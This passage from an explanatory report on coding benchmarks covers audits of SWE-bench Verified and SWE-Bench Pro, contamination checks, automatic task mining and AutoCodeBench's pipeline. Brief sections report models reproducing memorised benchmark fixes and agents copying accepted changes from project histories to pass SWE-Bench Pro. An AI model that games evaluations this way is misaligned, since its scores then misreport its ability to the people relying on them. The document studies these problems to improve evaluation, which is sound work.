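After the corrections, GPT-5 moved from last place to first on the airline tasks. The three models had been within 6 points of each other, a difference of three tasks, and the range widened to about 20 points. The original faults seem to have lowered GPT-5's score much more than Qwen3's, and checker errors can reverse a ranking when they affect models unequally. But some of the gains probably came from the clearer instructions, which made the tasks easier.

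τ²-bench initially inherited the faults because its builders hadn't updated the airline and shop tasks when Cuadron and colleagues reviewed it. Princeton University's *Benchmark* listing for τ-bench takes a different approach and removes faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. These include tasks that are impossible because they refer to dates in the past. Removing tasks avoids having to decide what the right answer should have been, but it shrinks a set that had only 50 tasks to begin with, so each remaining task has a larger effect on the score.

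## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro: mined tasks that passed review and failed later audits

τ-bench's builders had to invent every customer and decide what the right outcome was. Public software projects already contain many thousands of problems with known solutions, and the programmers who solved them often wrote tests at the same time. SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of 2,294 such problems from 12 Python projects. Its best-known successors are SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human experts screened, and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set from 41 projects. OpenAI recommended each of them as a measure of coding ability and withdrew each recommendation after an audit.

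### How builders mine a task

GitHub users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that the project's maintainers can accept or reject. Many accepted pull requests change both the program and its tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a simple example from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's check on usernames wrongly accepted names that ended in a line break. The pattern for a valid name ended in `$`, which in Python allows one final line break. The accepted change replaced `$` with `\Z`, which doesn't. Builders turn a change like this into a task in four steps:

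1. They restore the project to its state just before the change.
2. They use the text of the issue as the task description.
3. They split the accepted change in two. The edits to the program become the reference answer, and the edits to the tests go into the checker.
4. They run the tests with and without the reference answer and compare the results.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of useful test. A *fail-to-pass* test fails on the old program and passes once the reference answer is in place. In the Django task, such a test could submit a name with a final line break and check that Django rejects it. A *pass-to-pass* test, such as one checking that Django still accepts ordinary names, passes both times. Every task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, because otherwise an agent could pass by doing nothing. The agent sees the issue and the old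 program but not the new tests, and it succeeds only if its version passes all tests of both kinds.

The procedure proves that one solution passes the tests. Like FACET's trials, it doesn't show whether other correct solutions would pass or whether incomplete ones would fail. It also can't show whether a newcomer could learn everything the tests require from the issue, since the programmer who wrote the tests already knew the solution.

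### The review behind SWE-bench Verified

In the original SWE-bench, some tests rejected correct solutions, some issues were too vague, and some tests could fail because of the operating system or Python version. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, there were 93 developers, and three reviewed each task independently. They scored how clearly the issue defined the problem and how well the tests judged a solution, and they estimated how long a fix would take. The clarity scale ran from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or 3 meant the issue was too vague (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, *SWE-rebench V2*, 2026). OpenAI kept 500 of the tasks.

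SWE-bench Verified became the usual way to compare coding agents. Epoch AI at one point estimated that 5–10% of its tasks still contained errors. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because a test needs internet access. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

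### The February 2026 audit

OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The engineers found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

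These 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. The true share of broken tasks is at least that high, because nobody audited the other 362, but it is unlikely to be close to 59.4%, because tasks that a good model keeps failing are more likely to be broken. Like other audits that start from failures, this one will also have missed most tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, because o3 would probably have passed those tasks every time.

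If no honest solution could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, 2.7 points above the best score at the time. Small gains near that limit would be weak evidence of better coding ability.

One faulty task comes from pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. Its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's parts. The issue is a report that pyreverse ignores type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds, and a request to show them in the diagrams. The accepted solution included a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import this function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue.

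Suppose an agent solves the problem correctly but names its function `read_type_hint`. Python can't find `get_annotation`, so it stops before running any tests in that file. The agent fails even though the diagrams are right.

**Two missing requests.** Another faulty task comes from sympy, a Python library for algebra. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. For example, if a = 17², n = 5 and p = 17, then a and 0⁵ both leave remainder 0 when divided by 17, so the results should include 0.

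The task description covers only this missing zero. The accepted pull request also resolved two other issues and made the function work when p is composite, such as 15. Its tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's experiments, models often made the requested repair correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

Hidden names also affect other benchmarks. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that looks for names, file locations and exact texts that a test needs but the description doesn't give. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of development, 25 stages had a test that relied on a name or location an agent could not reasonably infer. Parts of the code with such a test failed in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. To check whether the names caused the failures, Ding withheld one hidden name at a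 time from the reference answer, and the tests failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases.

Removing the affected tests left SWE-Milestone's ranking of agents largely unchanged, so a benchmark can have many such faults and still rank agents reasonably well. But Ding also found that hidden names favour agents that reproduce the original programmers' choices. An agent may reproduce those choices because it follows the project's conventions well, or because it has seen the solution before.

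### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Contamination means that a model saw benchmark tasks or solutions during training. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its tasks, the projects they come from and the accepted changes are all public. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of these, also from Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't name. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 or 4.2.

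To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had access to each task's description, tests and reference answer, and had 15 turns to vary its approach. Another model rated how much task-specific knowledge each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a further check ruled out that GPT-5 had revealed too much in its prompts.

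All three models had memorized some tasks in detail. Given only the ID of the username task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced its description and the change from `$` to `\Z`. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for another task after seeing a short excerpt of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed by a third task's fix and quoted a code comment from that fix word for word.

These examples prove exposure but don't show how much it raised the scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points out of 100, and some of the passes on them may have been lucky guesses. The `edit_only` case also shows that a model can learn a hidden name from the project's own release notes without having seen the benchmark. Keeping a mined benchmark's task list private therefore offers only partial protection if the code is public.

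Another way to look for contamination is to test models on newer tasks. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) compared seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on tasks from March and April 2025. All seven did worse on the new tasks, but nobody had screened those by hand, so they may have been harder or more often broken. Comparing two versions of DeepSeek-V3 partly avoids this problem. The March 2025 version scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and the December 2024 version 35.2%, but on the new tasks they scored 21.3% and 21.9%. The newer version's advantage disappeared, as one would expect if it came from contamination, but the standard errors on the new tasks were 1.0 and 1.4 points, large enough to hide a modest real improvement.

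### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Its probes had found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro too, but much less, and no model could reproduce a complete reference answer.

In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng and Da (2025) tried to avoid the faults of earlier benchmarks. Their 1,865 tasks involve larger changes, some of which would take a professional days. People checked every task and added context to make it solvable. According to Badertdinov and colleagues, this context included lists of requirements and the names and signatures of functions that the tests use. A fault like the missing `get_annotation` should therefore have been rare.

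The best models passed 23.3% of the 731 public tasks at first and 80.3% eight months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of these tasks from July 2026. An automatic filter read the descriptions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- Agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code to see whether a programmer could have inferred a missing detail. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public set).
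- Five experienced engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference answer before they looked at the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. As in the February audit, faults could have gone unnoticed in the tasks that nobody reviewed, in this case the 445 that the filter passed over. The faults were of four kinds, which distort scores in different directions:

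| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't give, as with `get_annotation` | False rejection |
| Underspecified description | The description omits behaviour that the tests check, as in the sympy task | False rejection |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested change | False acceptance |
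| Misleading description | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False rejection |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a misleading task description from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

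The two reviews disagreed most about low-coverage tests, perhaps because low coverage is harder to notice. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agent review found low coverage in 30 tasks (4.1%).

### Why a model can pass broken tasks

If 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass a broken task, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of the broken tasks.

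A score of 80.3% means that the model passed about 587 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks by the agent review's count, or 105 of 249 by the engineers' count. The model probably failed some sound tasks too, which would make both numbers higher.

Low-coverage tests explain part of this, since an incomplete solution can pass them. But even if the model passed every task whose main fault was low test coverage, at least 26 of its passes (by the agent review) or 36 (by the engineers' labels) would have been on tasks with other faults. On those tasks, it may have inferred the expected name from the project's conventions, guessed correctly, or remembered the original change. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI's April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5 attached a warning about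 memorization to its SWE-Bench Pro score.

The 80.3% is therefore neither a lower nor an upper limit on what the model can do. Overly strict tests may have lowered the score, while weak tests and memorization may have raised it. Dividing the score by the share of sound tasks would give 115%, which is impossible, so the model must have passed some of the faulty tasks.

According to The Decoder, some agents have also copied accepted changes from the projects' histories, so the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026. After the switch, OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

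### Mining tasks automatically

Contamination makes new tasks valuable, but mining them by hand is slow. Much of the work is getting an old version of a project to run. Zhang and colleagues cite a set of 2,438 tasks whose builders spent more than 200 hours on this step. Several groups now use language models to do it.

Badertdinov and colleagues started the first version of SWE-rebench with about 450,000 pull requests. They kept those that resolved a single issue, changed the tests and met a few other conditions, which left about 153,400. A language model then read each project's instructions and wrote up to three installation recipes, revising them after errors. A recipe worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. They then ran the tests with and without the accepted change, which left 21,336 Python tasks.

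The second version covers 20 languages. Badertdinov and colleagues give the number of pull requests left after each step:

| Step | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 |
| Includes tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| Comes from a suitable project | 583,809 |
| Project runs, with at least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
| Language models judge the issue clear | 33,049 |
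| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

The last step removes *flaky* tests, which can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code. An agent does the installation, which cost a total of about $1,900 in model use. Testing the candidates took much more computing, about 26,400 hours of machine time.

Collecting tasks quickly and at scale weakens quality control. For the first version, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on the SWE-bench Verified reviews to predict which issues were clear and which tests were fair. Its predictions about clarity were correct 79% of the time, but always choosing the more common answer would have been correct 80% of the time. Its predictions about test fairness were correct 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer.

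The second version uses three untrained models and keeps a task only if all three rate its issue as clear. When Badertdinov and colleagues tested their chosen instructions on one model against the human labels, 83% of the issues it flagged were unclear, but it flagged only 10% of the unclear issues. Three models should catch more, though many vague issues probably remain.

They also label tasks that have other suspected faults, such as hidden names, and supply the names that the tests use. These labels seem informative. Within three attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 28% of sampled tasks without a suspected fault, but only 8% of those with one.

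Another 120,000 tasks have no linked issue, so a model writes their descriptions from the pull requests. Because the model has seen the solution, it may reveal it in the description. In a check of 509 such descriptions, 23% revealed some detail of the solution, though only 2.4% revealed the solution itself.

SWE-bench-Live puts more emphasis on recent tasks. Zhang and colleagues began with 1,319 Python tasks from issues posted since January 2024. An agent called RepoLaunch installs each project. Old projects often break when installed with newer versions of their dependencies, so a proxy server shows the agent only package versions that existed at the time. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since added 1,077 tasks in other languages, some from as recently as August 2026, and 65 Windows-specific tasks.

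Li and colleagues began with 8,100 issues to produce the 1,077 tasks. A language model rejected 59% of the issues as unreliable, and RepoLaunch got most of the remaining projects to run. More than half of those were then discarded because no test changed from fail to pass. Setting up a project costs about $1.70 on average, but each finished task required about three setups, so a finished task probably costs closer to $5.

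### Breaking working code on purpose

Mining is limited to changes that programmers have already made. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoids this limit through fault injection, which adds faults to a working project. It installs the project's current version once, breaks it in many ways, and keeps each fault that makes at least one existing test fail. The original code is the reference answer. A language model then writes an issue from the injected change, one of the failing tests and its error message. This is a form of solution-first construction, which AutoCodeBench also uses for self-contained problems.

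Yang and colleagues produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects in several ways:

| How the fault arises | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model deliberately adds a mistake to a function | 56.0% | 17,887 | 0.38¢ |
| A program makes random edits, such as changing an operator | 40.2% | 15,641 | none |
| A program combines several faults | 96.9% | 10,092 | none |
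| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 3.93¢ |
| A model undoes an earlier pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 5.53¢ |

The whole project cost $1,360 and took one person about 20 hours. The cost includes written issues for only about 10,000 of the faults. Writing issues for the rest, at 2.54 cents each, would have added about $1,000.

SWE-smith is mainly for training and has some drawbacks as a benchmark. The failing tests are already part of the project, so an agent may be able to run them and see exactly what to repair. The faults are new, but the correct code was already public, so a model may remember it.

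It is also unclear how closely injected faults resemble real ones. Yang and colleagues trained copies of a small model on different types of fault and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. The copy trained on deliberate mistakes scored 5.7%, compared with 9.2% for undone pull requests and 8.8% for rewritten functions. A model rewriting a function isn't asked to make mistakes, so its errors may be more natural.

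Newer methods build on this idea. *BugPilot* (2025) has agents add features to the same 128 projects and keeps the attempts that accidentally break an existing test. These faults were harder to repair than SWE-smith's for all three models in its comparison. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real repairs to get pairs of correct and faulty code, then trains a model on those pairs to introduce similar faults elsewhere.

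The latest mined sets and SWE-smith differ in what they offer:

| | SWE-rebench V2 | SWE-bench-Live, newer languages | SWE-smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Resolved issues | Resolved issues | Working code |
| Finished tasks | 32,079 | 1,077 | 50,137 |
| Yield | 5.5% of suitable pull requests | 13% of sampled issues | 50% of injected faults |
| Reported model costs | $1,900 for installation | About $1.70 per setup | $1,360 in total |
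| Age of the material | 2014–2025 | July 2025 to August 2026 | New faults in older code |
| Source of the description | Users' issues, screened by three models | Users' issues, screened by a model | A model, from the fault and a failing test |

All three methods run tests to confirm that the reference answer works. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro passed that check too, so passing it is weak evidence that a task has no hidden names or missing requirements. Nobody has audited the automatic sets as thoroughly as OpenAI audited the two reviewed ones.

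### Expert-written tasks and automatic audits

After the July audit, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers for testing models. A pull request's tests only have to confirm one change, while a benchmark's tests have to evaluate any solution. An author who writes the description and the tests together can make them agree from the start. Consistent with this, Ding found hidden requirements in a third or more of the tasks in benchmarks that used release notes or model-written summaries as descriptions, but in almost none of the tasks in benchmarks whose builders screened the tasks or wrote them to fit the tests.

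*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks of this kind, in which engineers wrote change requests for 87 open-source projects. The checker must give full marks to the reference answer and zero to both the untouched project and a change that has no effect. Nearly half of the tasks also come with other trial solutions, including correct alternatives, lazy attempts and attempts to cheat, all of which the checker must classify correctly. These trials directly test for false rejections and false acceptances.

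The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model got full marks in all five attempts. Pigott chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. Selecting for difficulty makes the benchmark useful for comparing strong models, but it may also favour broken tasks, as OpenAI's selection of 138 frequently failed tasks did. The extra trial solutions reduce this risk only for the tasks that have them.

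Expert authors don't guarantee quality either. People wrote Spider's queries and τ-bench's tasks by hand, and both contain wrong reference answers. Three developers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet at least 82 faulty tasks remained. Expert work is also hard to scale. Pigott's benchmark has 100 tasks, while SWE-rebench V2 has more than 32,000.

OpenAI also observed that agents now make it practical to look for faults on a large scale, by examining descriptions, tests and attempts in far more depth than before. Its audit suggests that agents are useful but miss some faults. The agent review found fewer broken tasks than the engineers did, and fewer than half as many cases of low test coverage. Finding a fault is also easier than building a sound checker, a skill that VerifierBench tests separately.

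The two approaches seem to work best together. Developers can prevent many mismatches by writing tasks specifically for the benchmark, and agents can then search for the ones they missed. Builders of training sets need tens of thousands of tasks and can tolerate some bad ones, so mining and checking tasks automatically is probably their only practical choice.

Other people need to be able to check the results. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the totals from its audits but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can remove the broken tasks and recompute the scores. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for contamination and a separate score on any cleaner subset. Private benchmarks are harder to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement reports 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE without disclosing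 what the tasks are or who checked them. As a compromise, Pigott publishes 24 tasks with their checkers and results and keeps the other 76 private to limit contamination.

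## AutoCodeBench: problems written backwards from working code

People who write programming exercises usually start with the problem, then solve it and write the tests. Language models make many mistakes when they work in this order, because to write a test they have to predict what a correct program would return. For AutoCodeBench, a model instead writes a working program first, the program is run to get the expected results, and the model writes the problem last. SWE-smith also starts from working code, but it breaks the code and has the tested model repair it, while AutoCodeBench has the tested model write the whole program.

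In *AutoCodeBench*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this method to produce 3,920 problems in 20 programming languages without human authors. The team, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, released the benchmark in August 2025 with 37,777 test cases, about 9.6 per problem.

### One function through the pipeline

The pipeline starts with a piece of real code from Stack-Edu, a collection of educational code from GitHub. Suppose the piece comes from a website for renting meeting rooms and reads the day's bookings from a database, merges overlapping ones and draws the busy hours on a calendar.

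DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, turns this seed into a program that runs on its own. It drops the database and the calendar and keeps the central idea:

```python
def merge_bookings(bookings):
    merged = []
    for start, end in sorted(bookings):
        if merged and start <= merged[-1][1]:
            merged[-1][1] = max(merged[-1][1], end)
        else:
            merged.append([start, end])
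    return merged
```

The function goes through the bookings in order of starting time. If a booking starts before or just as the previous busy period ends, the function extends that period. Otherwise it starts a new one. The model is instructed to make very simple seeds harder and very complicated ones simpler, so a solution can differ a lot from its seed.

Along with the solution, the model writes inputs for the tests but no expected results. Up to three simple inputs will appear in the problem as examples. At least seven others, including unusual cases, are for the hidden tests. A sandbox then runs the solution on every input and records what it returns:

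| Input | Recorded output | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `[[9, 11], [10, 12]]` | `[[9, 12]]` | example |
| `[[13, 14], [9, 10]]` | `[[9, 10], [13, 14]]` | example |
| `[]` | `[]` | hidden test |
| `[[9, 14], [10, 11]]` | `[[9, 14]]` | hidden test |
| `[[9, 11], [11, 12]]` | `[[9, 12]]` | hidden test |

The model turns each row into a line of test code, such as `assert merge_bookings([]) == []`. It is told not to add or change any cases, and the sandbox runs the solution against the finished tests to catch copying errors.

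The model then writes the problem, given the solution and the tests. For example, it might write, "Write a Python function `merge_bookings` that takes a list of bookings, each with a start and end hour, and combines the bookings that overlap." Chou and colleagues found that models often left out essential details, such as the name of the function the tests call. They therefore require each description to state the language, the task, all the names the tests use, and the form of the inputs and outputs. Each description must also include the examples and must not hint at the solution.

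The finished problems pass through three filters:

1. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a weaker model, attempts each problem ten times. The pipeline discards a problem if all ten attempts pass, which removed 25.1% of the Python problems.
2. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compares each description with its tests. It looks for faults such as mismatched names, random results and requirements that the description doesn't mention. The pipeline keeps a problem only if the model finds no fault.
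3. DeepSeek-V3 assigns each problem to a category, such as text processing or web development. The builders then draw problems from each category in turn.

Merging bookings is a textbook exercise, so the first filter would probably remove it. The weaker model failed all ten attempts at 2,428 of the final problems (62%). Many problems are also longer than the bookings example, and 1,622 of them require several functions or classes.

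### Fourteen of the languages are mostly translations

Chou and colleagues ran the full pipeline for only six languages: Python, C++, Java, JavaScript, Go and Shell. They had less code to start from in the other 14, and it was less varied, so they had a model translate leftover problems, with their solutions and tests, from one of the six. The model translated Python problems into R, Ruby, Elixir, Julia, Swift and Racket; Java problems into C#, Scala, Kotlin and Dart; JavaScript problems into PHP and TypeScript; C++ problems into Rust; and Shell problems into Perl.

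The six original languages account for 1,133 problems and the other 14, filled by translation, for 2,787, or about 71% of the benchmark. Translation gives each language 184 to 200 problems, a more even spread than in most earlier benchmarks, but it probably does less to cover what people use each language for. One of the paper's arguments for automation is that human annotators rarely know specialised areas such as communication software in Elixir. But a Python exercise translated into Elixir tests whether a model can write Elixir, and may not resemble what Elixir programmers mostly build.

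### What running the solution guarantees

Running the solution to get the expected results guarantees that at least one program passes every test and that none of the results are the model's guesses.

This does not guarantee that the solution does what it should. Suppose the model had left out `max` and written `merged[-1][1] = end`. Given bookings from 9 to 14 and from 10 to 11, the program would return `[[9, 11]]` and omit the busy hours from 11 to 14. The sandbox would record this as the expected result, so a correct program would fail.

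Whether that makes the task broken depends on the description. If it says that each combined booking ends when the last-starting one ends, the problem is odd but valid, because a reader can work out which output will pass the tests. If it only says to combine overlapping bookings, the tests contradict it. In a hand-made benchmark such as Spider, the reference answer is written to fit an existing question and can get it wrong. AutoCodeBench writes the question last, so a careful enough description could make almost any solution correct. The task's validity therefore depends on the description, which the sandbox cannot run.

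Even a sensible solution can produce a mismatch. The sample description doesn't specify whether a booking from 9 to 11 "overlaps" one from 11 to 12. The solution merges them because it uses `<=`. A programmer who reads "overlap" strictly would use `<`, return two separate bookings and fail the last hidden test.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the tests catch wrong programs. AutoCodeBench has about as many tests per problem as the original HumanEval, where about half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed. AutoCodeBench's instructions call for unusual cases, which should help, but its problems are also longer, with more chances for error. According to the paper, the second filter also checks whether the tests are comprehensive, but the published prompt for that filter contains no such rule.

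The abstract of the 2026 conference version says that the method guarantees correct and complete tests. Later in the paper, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2026) concede that they cannot fully ensure the quality of the descriptions or the completeness of the tests. They propose two or three rounds of checking by stronger models, which would require more computation.

### The human check and the verdict on the screen

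Six professional annotators looked at problems in the six original languages and judged 87.6% of them valid. The rate was lowest for Python:

| Python | Java | Go | C++ | JavaScript | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 93.3% |

The most common fault was an incomplete description. Some tests used a function or class whose name the description never gave. Others required a particular message for an unusual input, with wording no reader could have guessed. OpenAI's audits found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified, where people had written both the issues and the tests. Working backwards gives the model a better chance of avoiding this fault, because the tests already exist when it writes the description, but about one in eight AutoCodeBench problems still had some fault.

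Chou and colleagues don't give the number of problems that the annotators checked, so the margin of error is unknown. The annotators assumed that each description was right and checked whether the tests matched it, ignoring missing cases. The 87.6% is therefore evidence about how often the tests reject correct solutions, but it gives almost no information about how often they accept wrong ones. The annotators didn't check any of the translated problems, although translation can introduce more mismatches between a description and its tests.

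The annotators may also have been too lenient because the interface showed them an analysis and verdict from DeepSeek-R1 next to each problem. The quality filter had used the same model and prompt, and every problem in the benchmark had passed it, so the annotators will usually have seen a favourable verdict. People tend to stay close to an opinion they have just read, which psychologists call anchoring. If that happened here, the true share of valid problems is below 87.6%.

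The analysis may also have helped annotators by pointing them to a suspicious line in a long test. But a model that has missed a fault once will often miss it again, and a tired annotator could believe its explanation of why the test is fine. The annotators overruled the model fairly often, so they weren't simply copying it. An easy way to measure the effect would be to hide the model's verdict from half of them. Another would be to ask for their judgment before revealing the verdict, as OpenAI did with the engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro.

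### Scores in 2025 and the revised set

In the original evaluation of more than 30 models, Claude Opus 4 scored highest with 52.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 with 51.1% each. The share of problems that at least one model solved was 74.8%. The conference version added models from August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 raised the best score to 55.4%. The share of problems that at least one model solved rose only to 75.3%.

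These scores are out of date because much stronger models have appeared, and even in 2025 they understated what models could do. In the six languages that people checked, 66.9% of the problems were solved by at least one model and 33.1% by none. If the annotators' rate holds for all of these problems, 12.4% are faulty. If all the faulty problems are unsolvable, they make up more than a third of the unsolved ones. That still leaves at least 20.7% of the problems both valid and unsolved, so faulty problems don't explain all of the benchmark's difficulty.

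Another experiment suggests that some problem descriptions leave out information. When a model failed, Chou and colleagues gave it the error message and let it try again. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 48.1% to 59.7% over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. The researchers take this as a sign that models can debug their code. Debugging surely explains some of the gain, but an error message can also reveal a function name or an exact wording that the description left out.

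AutoCodeBench-Lite is a smaller set that leaves out problems that models solved fewer than two times. This should remove many of the broken tasks, along with some valid ones that were too hard for every model. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.5% on it.

*AutoCodeBench-V2* has 1,000 problems, made by repeatedly revising the original ones with the sandbox and leading proprietary models. After several bugs in the new set were fixed in February 2026, the scores of all models went up, so the bugs had most likely rejected correct solutions. Scores on the new set aren't comparable with those from 2025, because both the problems and their selection have changed.

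### Do the filters favour some models?

DeepSeek models write, judge and filter everything in AutoCodeBench. This may give them an advantage on the benchmark, because a model may write or approve problems that suit its own habits. Chou and colleagues chose a single family so that any advantage would at least be limited to that family. They also expected the first filter to reduce the advantage, because it removes problems that a DeepSeek model solves easily.

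To measure the effect, they took 3,600 problems in the six original languages and scored five models at each stage:

| Model | Before filtering | After the difficulty filter | After the quality filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

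Qwen lost more points to the difficulty filter than any other model, and Chou and colleagues read this as a penalty on smaller models. But a model with a lower starting score would lose more points even if the filter treated every model identically. Suppose the filter removes 30% of the problems, all of which every model could solve. A model that started at 51.4% would then score 30.6% (21.4 out of the remaining 70), and one that started at 39.9% would score 14.1% (9.9 out of 70). The first would lose about 21 points and the second about 26.

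The quality filter raised all five scores, as expected if it removed problems that correct programs fail. DeepSeek-R1, which did the judging, gained the most, at 7.5 points, but Gemini gained about 7 and o3 gained 6.8, so the judge's advantage looks small. o3 overtook DeepSeek-V3, the only change in the ranking. The paper concludes that the process may slightly favour DeepSeek models.

This analysis can only detect bias in the filters. DeepSeek-V3 had already written every solution and description before the first column of scores was measured, so all three columns include any advantage from authorship. That advantage might explain why DeepSeek-V3 led o3 at the start, or DeepSeek-V3 might have been better at these problems. Distinguishing the two would require a second set of problems, written by a different author from the same seeds, and a comparison of how each author's models do on both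 sets.

*Silencer* (Yuan et al., 2025) found that models score too high on benchmarks they generated themselves. It attributes this to the choice of subjects, the style of the language and wrong reference answers. Combining several generators reduced the effect to almost nothing and raised the average correlation with a human-made benchmark from 0.655 to 0.833. Running the solution, as AutoCodeBench does, should remove many wrong answers, but it does not affect subjects or style.

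### An uneven filter across languages

Claude Opus 4 scored 80.3% on the Elixir problems and 40.3% on the Python ones. It is very unlikely to be twice as good at Elixir, which has far fewer users and much less public code. The benchmark drops problems that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite solves ten times out of ten, and Chou and colleagues explain that this model is poor at rare languages. It fails many easy Elixir problems, so they stay in the benchmark, while easy Python problems are removed.

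The filter can account for only part of the gap. It removed 25.1% of the Python problems. If Opus 4 solved all of them, restoring them would raise its Python score to 0.251 + 0.749 × 0.403, or about 55%, which is still 25 points below its Elixir score, even if the filter removed no Elixir problems. Perhaps the leftover Python problems were easier than the ones the builders kept, or became easier in translation.

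Some popular languages also have suspiciously low scores. In the original evaluation, at least one model solved 97.5% of the Elixir problems but only 59.2% of the JavaScript problems. The figures for PHP and TypeScript, whose problems were translated from JavaScript, were 52.8% and 61.3%. The JavaScript problems may simply be harder, or they may have faults that the translations inherited. The annotators passed 89.0% of the JavaScript problems, which is evidence against faults unless they missed many.

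Scores in different languages are therefore not comparable. Comparing models within one language is safer, since they all face the same problems, but the filter still affects how far apart their scores are. In the conference version, five models of similar overall strength scored within 3.1 points of each other on four popular languages and within 6.3 points on four less common ones. Chou and colleagues suggest that developers have neglected the less common languages. That may be true, but the two groups also differ in which problems the filter removed.

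### Do generated sets rank models as hand-made ones do?

Individual scores on a generated benchmark matter less if it ranks models correctly. Chou and colleagues point out that Claude models lead both AutoCodeBench and SWE-bench, but this is weak evidence of a correct ranking because the two benchmarks could still rank the other models differently.

Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024), in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*, examined whether generated data can serve as a benchmark for language tasks rather than code. The data reflected the performance of different methods well on a simple task, recognising what a user wants, but less well on a harder one, finding the names of people and places in a text. Smaller models did better on data they had generated themselves, but larger models did not. The paper recommends generating data with several large models.

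Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) built EvoEval by having GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval's problems, for example to make them harder or to combine two into one. The scores of 51 models fell by 39.4% on average, with drops ranging from 19.6% to 47.7%, so the ranking changed considerably.

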